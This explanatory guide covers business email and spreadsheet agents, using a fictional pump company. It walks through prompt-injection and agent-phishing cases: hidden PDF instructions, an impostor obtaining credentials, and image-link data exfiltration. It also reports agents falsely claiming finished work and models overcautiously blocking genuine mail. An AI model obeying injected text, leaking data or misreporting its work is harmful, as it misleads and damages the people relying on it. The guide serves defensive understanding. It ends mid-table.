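# Using AI agents for business email and spreadsheets, and the security risks

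## How an email and spreadsheet agent works, and why incoming text can steer it

An AI agent for office work is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to software that lets it search mail, edit spreadsheet cells or start payments. The model runs in a loop, taking one step at a time until the task is done. Companies use these agents to sort inboxes, pay suppliers and compile reports. The agents also read text from outsiders, so an attacker with no password or malicious software can email the agent a cleverly worded message that gets it to use its access to harm the company.

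The large vendors all offer such agents. In October 2026, Google launched a Gemini workplace agent that connects to Gmail and Sheets, joining Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots (CBS News, *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*, 2026). Anthropic unveiled Claude Duet the same month (CNA, *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*), and Microsoft has Copilot Cowork. People already rely on these agents. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) describes using Muse, Dots and Duet for a few months to decide which emails deserve attention, but still rejecting every reply they draft.

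Marlow Pumps, a fictional company with eighty employees, sells and repairs water pumps. Its agent has three jobs. It sorts the shared inbox, which receives email from customers, suppliers and strangers. It pays the invoices that vendors email, after checking them against the vendor master file, a spreadsheet of approved suppliers and their bank details. Every Monday, it counts the past week's support tickets by product and type of fault, and puts the totals in a spreadsheet for the managers.

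### From trigger to result

*Your Mailbox Is Mine*, a security study by Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), divides an email agent into a model, a framework and an email service. The model interprets the request and picks the next step, but it has no direct connection to the mailbox. The framework is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the text the model receives, lists the available tools and carries out the model's requests. The email service stores the messages and searches, sends and deletes them within the permissions the company has granted. Marlow's agent also uses a spreadsheet service and a payment system, which work the same way.

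Suppose a gasket supplier emails Marlow an invoice for $2,300.

1. The email service notifies the framework of a new message, and the framework starts a run.
2. The framework puts together the model's input: Marlow's standing instructions, the task ("process this invoice"), the text of the email and a list of tools.
3. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Here it asks for the supplier's row in the vendor master file.
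4. The framework checks that the request is well formed and passes it to the spreadsheet service, which returns the row.
5. The framework adds the row to the text so far and runs the model again. This time the model asks for a search of the mailbox, to find the purchase order.
6. With the order, the amount and the bank account all in agreement, the model outputs a call that creates a payment. The framework either carries it out or holds it until a person accepts it.
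7. The model writes a sentence reporting what happened, with no tool call in it, and the run ends.

The framework can reject calls to nonexistent tools and calls that the agent's account has no permission to make. It has much less information for detecting a valid call made for a bad reason. For example, it receives the same payment request whether the model took the account number from the vendor master file or from the last line of the invoice.

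How an agent is started affects how much an outsider controls. Some assistants act only when someone asks. In Outlook, for example, a user can type a command telling Copilot to flag, move or delete messages, and is there to notice if the wrong ones disappear. Other agents start when a message arrives. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) lists tasks triggered by an incoming email or Teams message, as well as prompts that run on a schedule. When an email triggers the task, its sender chooses when the agent reads it. Other agents run unattended. Claude Duet works on a remote machine, can check the user's accounts every few hours and gets in touch only when something needs approval or attention, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*. Google's Gemini agent can even have its own email address, so people can write to it as they would to a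 colleague, as IT Masters Mag reported in *Google Cloud presenta el nuevo agente Gemini para empresas* (2026).

Agents differ in whether a person approves each action. According to Microsoft's overview, users approve every action Cowork takes. Duet displays a message or payment before it goes out. These products may be the exception. Of the 63 email-agent applications that Wu and colleagues examined, 57 ran fully automated workflows and only six required confirmation for sensitive operations.

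### What the model receives

All the text the model has at a given step is its context. Wu and colleagues write the context at step *t* as

*C<sub>t</sub>* = ⟨*P<sub>sys</sub>*, *I<sub>u</sub>*, *M<sub>t</sub>*, Ω⟩

where *P<sub>sys</sub>* is the standing instructions, *I<sub>u</sub>* the user's request, *M<sub>t</sub>* the mailbox content retrieved so far and Ω the set of available tools. For an agent like Marlow's, *M<sub>t</sub>* has to stretch to cover spreadsheet rows, ticket descriptions and whatever else the tools return. The subscript is there because this part changes as the run goes on. It may be empty at the first step and hold forty emails by the tenth.

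Marlow's staff write the standing instructions and the request, and the framework's developers define the tools, but outsiders can write much of *M<sub>t</sub>*. In the attack that Wu and colleagues study, the attacker knows only the victim's email address and has no access to the victim's device, password, mail server or agent software. The damage depends on what the agent's account is allowed to do.

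This matters mainly because the model doesn't separate the four parts in the way that a database separates a command from the records it searches. According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), everything in the context gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model processes. Simon Willison, a software developer, named this problem *prompt injection* in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

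Early concerns about prompt attacks were mostly about users who typed hostile prompts themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the attacker could be someone else. When an application retrieves web pages or documents for the model, anyone who can write them can try to instruct it, which the paper called *indirect prompt injection*. The researchers demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. When a user let the chatbot read the page open in the browser, instructions on that page worked even if the user could not see them. The paper already identified email as a delivery route and warned that an assistant able to read and send mail could spread an injected instruction from inbox to inbox like a computer worm.

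### Why labels do not settle who has authority

In response, developers train models to rank instructions by role. In current systems, the framework labels each part of the context with a role, such as system, user or tool. An incoming email normally ends up in the tool role, and the model should use text in that role as information but never follow it as instructions.

In principle, a model should be able to tell who is speaking, and *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Each message opens with a reserved marker, followed directly by the role. If an outsider types an imitation of the marker into an email, the software converts the imitation into ordinary characters, so a genuine marker can come only from the framework. To identify the speaker, a model would only have to look back to the last genuine marker and read the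 role beside it, which even a very small network could do.

Models learn a looser rule because the marker, layout and style agree in nearly all training conversations. Requests sound like a user, and blocks of data look like tool output. A model can therefore do well in training by relying on style or layout, and this shortcut fails only when someone deliberately makes the cues conflict, as an attacker does.

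In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured the effect inside the models. They wrapped the same web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from a model's internal activity. Because the text was the same each time, the classifier could only learn the trace left by the label. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. Passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct labels and 83% with no labels. When they labeled the whole conversation as user text, those passages still scored 85% as "reasoning" and only 2% as "user".

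Attacks succeeded more often when that confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation could have another cause, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect directly. They reworded forged reasoning that had been fooling models, keeping the argument but removing its style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

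Ye and colleagues mainly emphasize style. Edelman and colleagues find that fake layout matters too, that the relative importance of the two varies by model, and that combining them works best. Their main test suits office agents because the injected tasks were ordinary chores from the same pool as the user's real requests, in settings that included email, calendars and bank accounts. It measured whether the model mistook who was speaking, rather than whether it would do something harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the injected chore 72.5% of the time, and every other model did so more than 95% of the time. On a second set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 followed malicious instructions in 28.6% of cases when they came from the real user and 29.7% when they came from a tool. It refused most of them, but their source made almost no difference. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters,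 whereas a careful framework might strip some of them out.

Many applications paste outside text straight into the user's message, as Willison notes in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*. The text is then mislabeled before the model receives it. If Marlow's invoice workflow did this, the supplier's email would be labeled as coming from the user, who is entitled to give the model instructions.

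A label records only the channel that text came through. An email from Marlow's finance director and one from a thief posing as the director both arrive labeled as tool output, so even a model that read its labels perfectly could not use them to tell the two emails apart.

### Prompt injection and agent phishing

Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) distinguishes indirect prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in material the agent is processing, from *agent phishing*, where an impostor sends a believable request through a normal channel and the agent grants it without checking who sent it.

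In a case from September 2025, a researcher hid instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background. The user asked the agent in Notion, a note-taking and document service, only for a summary, but the agent followed the hidden instructions. It read a client list and sent the data out inside a web search, as Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*.

For the second, Varonis built a test agent with a mailbox of invented business data. Varonis then emailed the agent from an outside Gmail account, posing as "Dan", a team lead who needed access to a staging environment (the company's test copy of its systems) during an outage. The agent found cloud keys, database passwords and server logins in the mailbox and sent them back in plain text, even when instructed to verify identities first. Varonis sells data-security products and reports only a handful of scenarios on a single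 setup, so the test shows that this failure happens but can't establish how often.

The line between the two is blurry, as Varonis concedes, because any request contains a kind of instruction. Willison's own example of injection, an email telling the assistant that its owner wants password resets forwarded to a new address, could count as either. The distinction still matters when a company chooses defenses. Software that looks for hidden or forged instructions would find none in Dan's email, which was an ordinary sentence in plain view, so catching it requires checking who Dan is.

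### The lethal trifecta

Both attacks do the most harm when the agent can reach private data, takes in untrusted content and has some way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the *lethal trifecta*. An attacker can then write content that gets the agent to collect private data and send it to the attacker. Each of Marlow's jobs meets all three conditions unless someone has removed one.

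| Job | Private data | Untrusted content | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the inbox | Customer and staff correspondence | Every incoming message | Replies and forwards; links or images in a summary |
| Paying invoices | Vendor bank details, contracts | Invoices and the emails around them | Emails to vendors; the payment itself |
| Counting tickets | Customer records | Ticket descriptions | The emailed report; links or images in the spreadsheet |

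The last column is the easiest to get wrong. Even if Marlow forbids its agent to send mail, the inbox job can still leak data, because a program that displays an image first requests it from a web address, and the address can carry stolen text. According to Willison, Superhuman, an email application, had this weakness in January 2026. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one hostile email caused the application to send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's online form. Copilot Cowork had a related hole that May. It could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those emails could leak data as soon as the user opened them. Microsoft 365 Copilot also had a leak, known as EchoLeak, in 2025.

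People tend to overlook the untrusted content in the ticket job because counting looks like arithmetic. Companies often turn support emails into tickets automatically, so a stranger's words can reach an internal system without any employee reading them. The security firm Zenity Labs used this path in August 2025. A support email became a ticket, and a programmer's AI assistant that opened the ticket sometimes sent a secret access token to the attacker. Marlow's agent has to read the ticket descriptions if it sorts tickets by type of fault, but not if it only adds up a product field that staff fill in.

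The invoice job fits the trifecta less neatly, because Willison's rule is about stolen data and a fraudster can take Marlow's money without stealing data. The attack only requires an agent that reads untrusted content and has the power to pay. Falsifying results doesn't even require the power to pay, since a ticket that distorts the Monday totals does harm even if nothing leaves the company.

Willison recommends removing one of the three, usually the ability to send data out, because that reduces the agent's usefulness the least. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, does this by restricting outbound network requests. OpenAI says injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer.

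Anthropic thinks the model and its safeguards can now provide much more of the protection. It commissioned a test of its programming agent, Claude Code, with a separate safeguard called auto mode screening the agent's actions. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models, including Opus 5, which Edelman and colleagues fooled more than 95% of the time. Both results can be right, because the commissioned test covered a finished product with its safeguards running, while the other gave the attacker unusually free use of the tool output. Claude Duet also uses auto mode, but the 720 attempts targeted a programming tool, not an inbox. Willison would like independent confirmation, and for now prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that an attacker could use to do harm.

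## Which office tasks agents complete reliably

Even without an attacker, an agent can pay the wrong supplier or lose a customer's complaint, and how often it does so depends largely on how much it has to work out for itself. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, completed 97% of a set of simple office tasks with explicit instructions. It completed 1.5% of a harder set, where it had to find the right records and company rules on its own. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications and running agents on them, though the low score on the harder set is unlikely to help it sell agents.

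### Explicit instructions and messy offices

The harder set has more than 1,200 tasks from sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Zapier publishes 600 of them and keeps the rest private for scoring, so developers can't tune their models to the answers. Each task simulates a small company with its own inbox, spreadsheets, customer records and chat channels, drawing on 47 simulated applications. The agent gets a single request and can't ask questions. It has one tool for searching about 500 operations, such as reading a range of spreadsheet cells, and another for carrying out the one it picks.

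In one published task, the agent has to add a fire drill to a project board. The details are in an inbox of 36 messages, in the latest unread email from the facilities team that company policy allows the agent to use. A spreadsheet of policies forbids acting on drafts or superseded notices. The two newest facilities emails are a draft and a superseded notice, so an agent that opens the newest message and acts on it creates the wrong entry.

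A program then inspects the simulated applications, ignoring the agent's final message and the steps it took. Six of the fire drill task's eleven checks are for things that should not have happened, such as an entry based on the draft or a post in the wrong chat channel. The agent gets credit only if every check passes.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in April, at 9.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 7.6%. Shepard and Salimans wanted a hard test, so these scores don't estimate how often an agent would succeed at an average company. They started from workflows that Zapier's customers had complained about, used AI models to write tasks based on them, and then made the easy ones harder by adding irrelevant records, near-identical names and rules that override each other.

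Two side experiments are more useful to someone setting up an agent. When the researchers added hints about which operations to use, but not the values to enter, even small models scored around 80% to 100%. Replacing the full tool catalog with only the tools each task needed, in a simpler format, raised Gemini's score from 9.6% to 14.3%. Marlow's three jobs repeat daily or weekly, so its staff can write down once where the vendor master file is, which column holds the account number and what to do when an order is missing. Those instructions should move each job somewhat closer to the 97% end of the range.

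Marlow would also have to test the model it plans to use. Opus and Gemini scored nearly the same in April, but of the tasks that at least one of them solved, the other failed about 70%.

### Why the same model scores 56% and 79%

Scores have risen quickly since then. In November 2026, the top entry on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* scored 56.32% at $1.69 per task, and the runner-up scored 54.34% at $0.88. The top entry is Gemini 4 Neon, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Zapier has kept correcting the benchmark, now at version 1.0.6, so a little of the rise may come from repaired tasks.

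The same model scores 79.3% on *AutomationBench-AA*, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It uses Zapier's private tasks, with Zapier's cooperation, so the gap comes from the scoring. *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides the checks into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that are already met at the start and that the agent must not break. The score is the share of objectives completed without breaking a guardrail. An agent that achieves nine out of ten objectives and breaks no guardrail earns 90% on that task, whereas Zapier would record a failure.

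The 657 tasks have nearly 12,000 checks, or about 18 each, so even a small error rate per check can leave many tasks with at least one error. If an agent passed each check 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all 18 in 0.97<sup>18</sup> ≈ 58% of tasks. This is only a rough estimate, because real errors cluster in the same tasks.

The right way to score a task depends on whether partly finished work is useful. If Marlow's agent files 38 of 40 emails correctly, it has saved someone most of the work. But a payment with the right amount and invoice number is worthless if the bank account is wrong, so all-or-nothing scoring suits the invoice job better.

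Broken rules account for much of the remaining failure. Without the guardrail condition, the best models complete 94% of objectives. When Artificial Analysis launched its version in July, every model it tested broke guardrails, at rates from 0.46 to 1.26 per task. A low rate isn't always a good sign. Gemma 3 27B, an old and fairly weak model, now averages 0.00, probably because it changes very little.

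Scores by department are a poor guide to which tasks to give agents. In July, finance looked hardest, with models completing about a third of its objectives on average, compared with roughly 60% in support and operations. On Zapier's leaderboard, the best finance score is now 65%, ahead of support at 46% and human resources at 43%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the July ones average many models and give partial credit. Still, a company that ruled out finance work based on the July figures would have had to reconsider within months.

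### False reports of success

Shepard and Salimans report that the April models often gave up too soon when a first search found nothing, or looked where the data would normally be, for example in the customer database when this company kept it in a spreadsheet. Given a list of twelve emails or eight sales leads, they frequently handled only some and then wrote a summary as though they had handled them all. They also paraphrased text that they were instructed to include exactly.

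In most of these failures, the agent reported that it had done the job. Opus 4.7 did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. Since Opus failed about 90% of the tasks, it falsely reported success in roughly 65% of all its runs. Assuming it also reported success whenever it did succeed, its reports of success were correct only about 13% of the time. That share would be much higher on easier tasks, because it would fail less often.

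*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes two agents that made false reports about their work. One had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. It noted in its reasoning that it couldn't read or attach the file, but two steps later it sent an email saying the handbook was attached. The other agent clicked the pay button on a flight-booking site and reported a payment confirmation that had never appeared. It then added both flights to the user's calendar as confirmed, so anyone who checked the calendar would have seen evidence of a booking that nobody had verified.

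Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 partly because the model sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed in November. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to the summary from OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Such omissions can mislead even if everything in the agent's report is true. If Marlow's agent can't open two of Monday's invoices and reports that it has processed eleven, nobody knows to look for the other two.

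A company therefore has to check the work independently of the agent's summary. Ordinary software can do much of this. A short script can compare the number of invoices that arrived with the number that have a recorded outcome, or confirm that an email supposed to carry an attachment has one.

### Finished documents and spreadsheets

AutomationBench mostly tests whether an agent changes the right records. Two other tests from 2026 assess the files an agent produces, and their results suggest that agents find a spreadsheet's numbers easier to get right than its presentation.

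*Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, presents OfficeEval, a benchmark of 200 practical Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from a national computer-skills exam in China. Software marks the results against 7,118 criteria, such as whether a heading has the right font. Models that had to write a program in one pass, without seeing whether it worked, earned at most 36.6% of the points. Agents that could run and repair their programs scored higher, with Claude Code at 53.0% and OpenAI's Codex at 68.8%. Answers that exam candidates had posted online averaged 95.5%.

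Codex scored 82.2% in Excel, 67.0% in PowerPoint and 57.4% in Word. Apart from crashes, it lost hardly any points by skipping or misunderstanding an instruction. The researchers attribute 97% of the remaining loss, by a classification they call approximate, to details of how Office represents things, such as the exact name of a built-in style or the code for a color. In one Excel task, Claude Opus 4.7 got every formula right and lost 13 points on the chart. A wrong chart style is one of the less worrying mistakes because someone who opens the file will usually notice it. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it has since trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow templates and professional conventions more closely.

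On 23 of the 200 tasks, Codex scored lower than the same model working in one pass, sometimes because a later fix damaged a document that had been fine. An agent that edits a shared workbook should therefore work on a copy or in a program that keeps earlier versions.

The second test, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, comes from the Chinese technology company Baidu and uses longer jobs. Office workers proposed 1,715 tasks, and experts narrowed these down to 100 that a junior employee could do, such as building a report from several files. People needed 2.32 hours per task on average. The score for a task is

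Score = *U* × max(0, Σ *w<sub>c</sub>* *I<sub>c</sub>*) / *S*<sup>+</sup>

*U* is 1 if the file passes every basic check, such as opening properly and being editable, and 0 otherwise, so one corrupted file means no credit for the task. Each *I<sub>c</sub>* is 1 if item *c* on the marking list applies and 0 if it doesn't. *w<sub>c</sub>* is the number of points for that item, which is negative for damage the user would have to repair. *S*<sup>+</sup> is the highest total available.

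The scoring is strict. Human workers averaged 27.79 out of 100, even counting only the best human attempt at each task. The best model, GLM-5.2, averaged 17.91. People scored zero on 29% of the tasks, and the models on 38% to 51%. But the models were much cheaper. Qwen3.7-Plus, which scored 17.51, took about 12 minutes and cost $0.22 per task, while the estimated market price for a person's work was $6.86. Both people and models did worse on longer tasks, and the models' scores fell more steeply.

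Zhou and colleagues tested five Chinese models and none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the gap between people and the best current agents is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. In their tests with Kimi K2.6, the agent scored 14.41 when it edited files by writing code and 0.78 when it could only click and type on the screen. For long spreadsheet jobs, a company should prefer an agent that works on the file directly.

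### Correct work that leaks data

None of these scores measure whether the agent told someone something it shouldn't have. Baek and colleagues, from the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes, tested this in June 2026, without attacking the agents, on 12 ordinary tasks, including refunds, technical support, scheduling and employee onboarding. The files contained both information the task required and information the recipient wasn't supposed to see. In one task, the agent had to send the attendees of a meeting a summary of the last one, using notes that also recorded that the agent's own company was considering suing the other side.

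Each institute built its own test software and ran every task ten times with each of three large models not named in the study. A fourth model simulated the user and graded the runs against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software). People reviewed a tenth of the runs.

The agents met 74% to 94% of the individual criteria for correct work and 80% to 100% of those for safe handling of data. But only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute.

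Agents that did their work correctly could still leak information. In one task, a customer asked about a delayed laptop and kept pressing for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs, two models met every criterion for correct work on this task, but none of their runs was fully safe. The third model made no unsafe disclosures and did the task almost as well, so it was possible to be helpful here without leaking.

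Agents were generally careful with passwords and similar secrets. They had more trouble when a customer pressed them, or when a fact was appropriate to share with only some readers. They also made up contact details. In an onboarding task, agents sent several emails to addresses they had guessed from the company's name, which can belong to strangers.

The surrounding software also affected the results. The strongest model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of runs on Singapore's six tasks when Singapore ran them, and in 35.0% when Korea ran the same tasks on its own system. A model's published score therefore doesn't show how it will behave in Marlow's setup. Marlow would learn more from a trial on a few dozen old emails, with sending switched off.

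### Choosing what to hand over

Even the best agents leave mistakes in many complicated tasks. A company can still let an agent finish a task alone if someone would soon notice a mistake without relying on the agent's report, if they could undo it, and if it would do little harm in the meantime. If the task fails any of these conditions, the agent can prepare the work and a person can take the last step. Each of Marlow's jobs includes some steps that an agent can finish alone and some that need a person.

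| Step | Would someone notice an error? | Can they undo it? | Likely cost | Who finishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and route email | Usually, when it reaches the wrong person | Yes, if the agent can't delete | Low, apart from urgent messages | Agent |
| Reply to a customer | Perhaps only if the customer complains | No | An apology, or a leak | Person, from a draft |
| Match an invoice to its order and supplier | Yes, if a person sees both before paying | Yes, no money has moved | A few minutes | Agent |
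| Pay the invoice | Often not until the supplier chases the money | Often not | Up to the full amount | Person |
| Count tickets by product | Yes, the totals should match the ticket system | Yes | Low | Agent or a formula |
| Sort tickets by type of fault | Rarely, since a wrong total looks like a right one | Yes, until managers act on it | A misdirected repair budget | Agent, with a person checking a sample |

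In the inbox job, a sorting mistake does the most harm when nobody notices it. If the agent sends a sales inquiry to the repair team, someone forwards it, but a safety complaint in the junk folder can go unread for weeks. Marlow can let the agent sort everything as long as an employee looks through the junk folder every day.

Matching invoices takes most of the time and carries little risk, so an agent can save a lot of work without the power to pay. The person who releases the payment should see the account number directly from the vendor master file, because agents' reports that such details match have proved unreliable. Even small payments to long-standing suppliers are risky to automate, though they would often be safe if attackers couldn't email fake invoices.

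The ticket report is the most harmless of the three when it only counts tickets by product, but a spreadsheet formula costs less and gets the same answer every time. Sorting tickets by type of fault requires reading what customers wrote, which a formula can't do. To check the agent's sorting, an employee can re-sort thirty tickets by hand each Monday and compare the results before the totals go to the managers.

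## Sorting an inbox when some of the mail is phishing

Most of the mail in Marlow's shared inbox is genuine, but some is phishing, sent by impostors who want a password, data or money. The agent has to work out what each message is about and whether its sender can be trusted. Ordinary software can do part of the sender check before the model reads the message.

### From new message to finished action

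A cautious setup handles each email in five steps.

1. The framework fetches the message and starts a separate run for it, so that the text of one email can't affect how the agent handles another.
2. The framework authenticates the sender. It reads the results of the standard checks that Marlow's own mail server has run, then looks up the address in the company's lists of staff, customers and suppliers.
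3. The framework extracts the text. It drops anything a human reader wouldn't see, which is one place attackers put instructions for agents, and writes out the real address of each link beside the words that the email displays for it.
4. The model classifies the message by picking from a fixed list, such as order, repair, invoice, complaint or suspected phishing. It has no tools at this step, so a hostile email can do no worse than end up in the wrong category.
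5. Depending on the category, the framework adds a label, asks the model to draft a reply, sends an answer or escalates the message to a person.

Authentication comes early because its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is, whereas a model judging the sender from the message alone has to rely on text the sender wrote.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

Anyone can put any address in the "From" line of an email. Mail servers use three standards to detect forged addresses, but each proves less than people tend to assume.

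According to M3AAWG, an industry group that works against email abuse, SPF (Sender Policy Framework) compares the network address of the server delivering a message with the domain in the message's return address. The domain is the part after the @ sign, and its owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send for it. But the return address is a separate field that most readers never see, and it can differ from the "From" line.

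DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature to a message. Under the standard, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), the owner of the signing domain claims "some responsibility" for the message. A valid signature shows that nobody changed the signed parts in transit, but not that they are true. This limit applies to the "From" line too, even when it displays the signing domain (Hansen, *DomainKeys Identified Mail*).

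A thief could therefore pass SPF and DKIM with their own domain while displaying a supplier's address. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) defines the current version of a check that prevents this. A message passes DMARC only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. Under the usual setting, two subdomains of the same organization match. The domain's owner can also ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail, but receivers don't have to comply.

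A DMARC pass means that the owner of the displayed domain authorized its use. It doesn't verify the part of the address before the @ sign, and it has no bearing on whether the owner is honest. Suppose a thief wants to pose as Marlow's gasket supplier, Harrow Gaskets:

| What the thief does | DMARC result | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Forges Harrow's exact address | Fail, if Harrow has set up DMARC | The failed check |
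| Registers a domain that looks like Harrow's | Pass | The domain isn't in the vendor master file |
| Opens a free email account under the name "Harrow Gaskets" | Pass | The address isn't in the vendor master file |
| Breaks into Harrow's real mailbox | Pass | A phone call to Harrow about the request |

Darktrace, which sells email security, examined 17.8 million phishing emails and found that 62% passed DMARC, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). A failure doesn't prove fraud either, because some genuine messages fail, for example after a mailing list has altered them. A pass is useful to Marlow mainly because it confirms which domain a message came from, so the framework can then check whether Marlow does business with the domain's owner.

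### How much the agent's instructions matter

Many honest senders, such as a new customer asking about a pump, won't be on any list. The model has to judge their messages directly, and how well it does this depends heavily on its standing instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured this effect with a benchmark called PhishNChips, which tested 11 models with 10 different sets of instructions on 2,000 emails, for 220,000 evaluations in total. Half the emails were phishing, with real malicious links from public lists and text written by an AI model. For each email, the model had to decide whether to follow the link or block it.

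Recall is the share of phishing emails that the model blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine emails that it blocks by mistake. Both are needed to describe the results, because a model that blocked every email would have perfect recall.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, missed under 1% of the phishing when its instructions told it to protect the user and err on the side of caution. It missed 97% when they described it as the assistant to a busy boss who didn't want time wasted on checking routine business. Nothing in the second set of instructions was malicious, and a company could easily write something similar for an agent meant to save time. The cautious instructions were no better suited to real work, because the model also blocked roughly 83% of genuine mail when following them.

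The other models showed the same tradeoff. On average, models with security-first instructions let through 7% of phishing and blocked 57% of genuine mail. With efficiency instructions, they let through 55% of phishing and still blocked 26% of genuine mail. When asked for a balance, they let through 30% of phishing and blocked 30% of genuine mail.

Litvak got much better results by telling the models to decide mainly by whether the sender's domain and the link's domain belonged together, because ordinary phishing often comes from one domain and links to another. With these instructions, GPT-4o-mini reached 93.7% recall with a 3.8% false positive rate.

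Litvak developed this type of instruction on Google's Gemini models, and it also worked on most of the other models. But some that had already caught nearly all the phishing got worse at it. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of phishing before the instruction and 75.4% after. Before the instruction, it had also blocked 81% of genuine mail, so it caught much of that phishing by blocking almost everything. Litvak treats the drop as a sign that narrow instructions can keep a model from using its broader judgment, which may still be right.

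### Why matching domains are weak evidence

The rule catches phishing only when the sender's domain differs from the link's. An attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both. The model will then correctly find a match, but a match is evidence only that one party controls both the address and the link, and that party could be an attacker or a real supplier. DMARC has the same limitation.

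GPT-4o-mini's recall fell to 30.1% on the benchmark's 73 phishing emails of this kind. Across all the models, recall with the domain-matching instructions was 84.6% on other phishing but only 43.1% on emails with matching domains. With minimal instructions that didn't mention domains, the models caught 81.2% of the matching-domain emails, so the rule led them to miss phishing they would otherwise have caught. In one case, Grok 4.1 identified a link's path as odd but let the email through because the domains matched.

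Qwen 3 did best, catching 94.5% of the matching-domain phishing emails. Litvak says models like this one weighed other signals despite the narrow instructions. But under the same instructions, Qwen also blocked 43.3% of genuine mail, so much of its success may come from a tendency to block mail in general.

Litvak also tried warning the models that attackers can register matching domains. GPT-4o-mini's recall on those emails recovered to 76.7%, with an 8.2% false positive rate. The same warning made Claude Haiku block 67.6% of genuine mail. A company that changes its model therefore has to test its instructions again, even if they worked well with the old one.

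The warning also asked models to judge whether a domain was well established, which they couldn't do from the email. GPT-4o-mini called one attacker-registered domain "established". Looking up when the domain was registered, or whether Marlow has ever exchanged mail with it, would remove the need to guess. Litvak recommends such lookups but didn't test them.

The test emails limit what these results can say about a real inbox:

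- An AI model wrote all the text. The genuine emails never used urgent language or asked anyone to verify an account, though real companies do both.
- In 98.4% of the genuine emails, the sender and link domains matched. Real mail often links elsewhere, as when a customer shares a document through Google Docs. When Litvak tried 100 additional genuine emails with links to other domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%.
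- The models saw no SPF or DKIM results and no history of earlier correspondence, both of which could have helped.
- With only 73 matching-domain emails, each model's recall on them is uncertain by about 10 to 12 percentage points.

Litvak chose fast, inexpensive models that a company might run on every message. Newer models have since replaced many of them, so the exact percentages will have changed. The domain rule still has the same weakness, because that weakness comes from what the rule checks.

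### What the percentages mean for a day's mail

Half the emails in the benchmark were phishing, whereas in a real inbox nearly all are genuine. This makes a small false positive rate much more troublesome. If *p* is the share of mail that is phishing, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then the share of flagged messages that really are phishing is

*pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose Marlow receives 1,000 emails a day, 10 of them phishing, and its agent matches GPT-4o-mini's best result. The agent catches about 9.4 of the phishing emails (10 × 0.937) and misses about 0.6, or roughly three in a five-day week. It also flags about 38 genuine emails (990 × 0.038), so only one in five of the roughly 47 emails it flags each day is phishing.

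In the benchmark, recall fell by about half on average when attackers used matching domains. If recall halves here too, the agent misses 5.3 phishing emails a day instead of 0.6. The number of false alarms stays the same, so only one flagged message in nine is phishing.

False alarms can also be a problem, even if recall holds up. If a fifth of genuine mail links to another company's domain, and the agent blocks 72% of those messages and 3.8% of other genuine mail, it raises about 173 false alarms a day.

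| Situation | Phishing caught per day | Phishing missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of flagged mail that is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark result | 9.4 | 0.6 | 38 | 20% |
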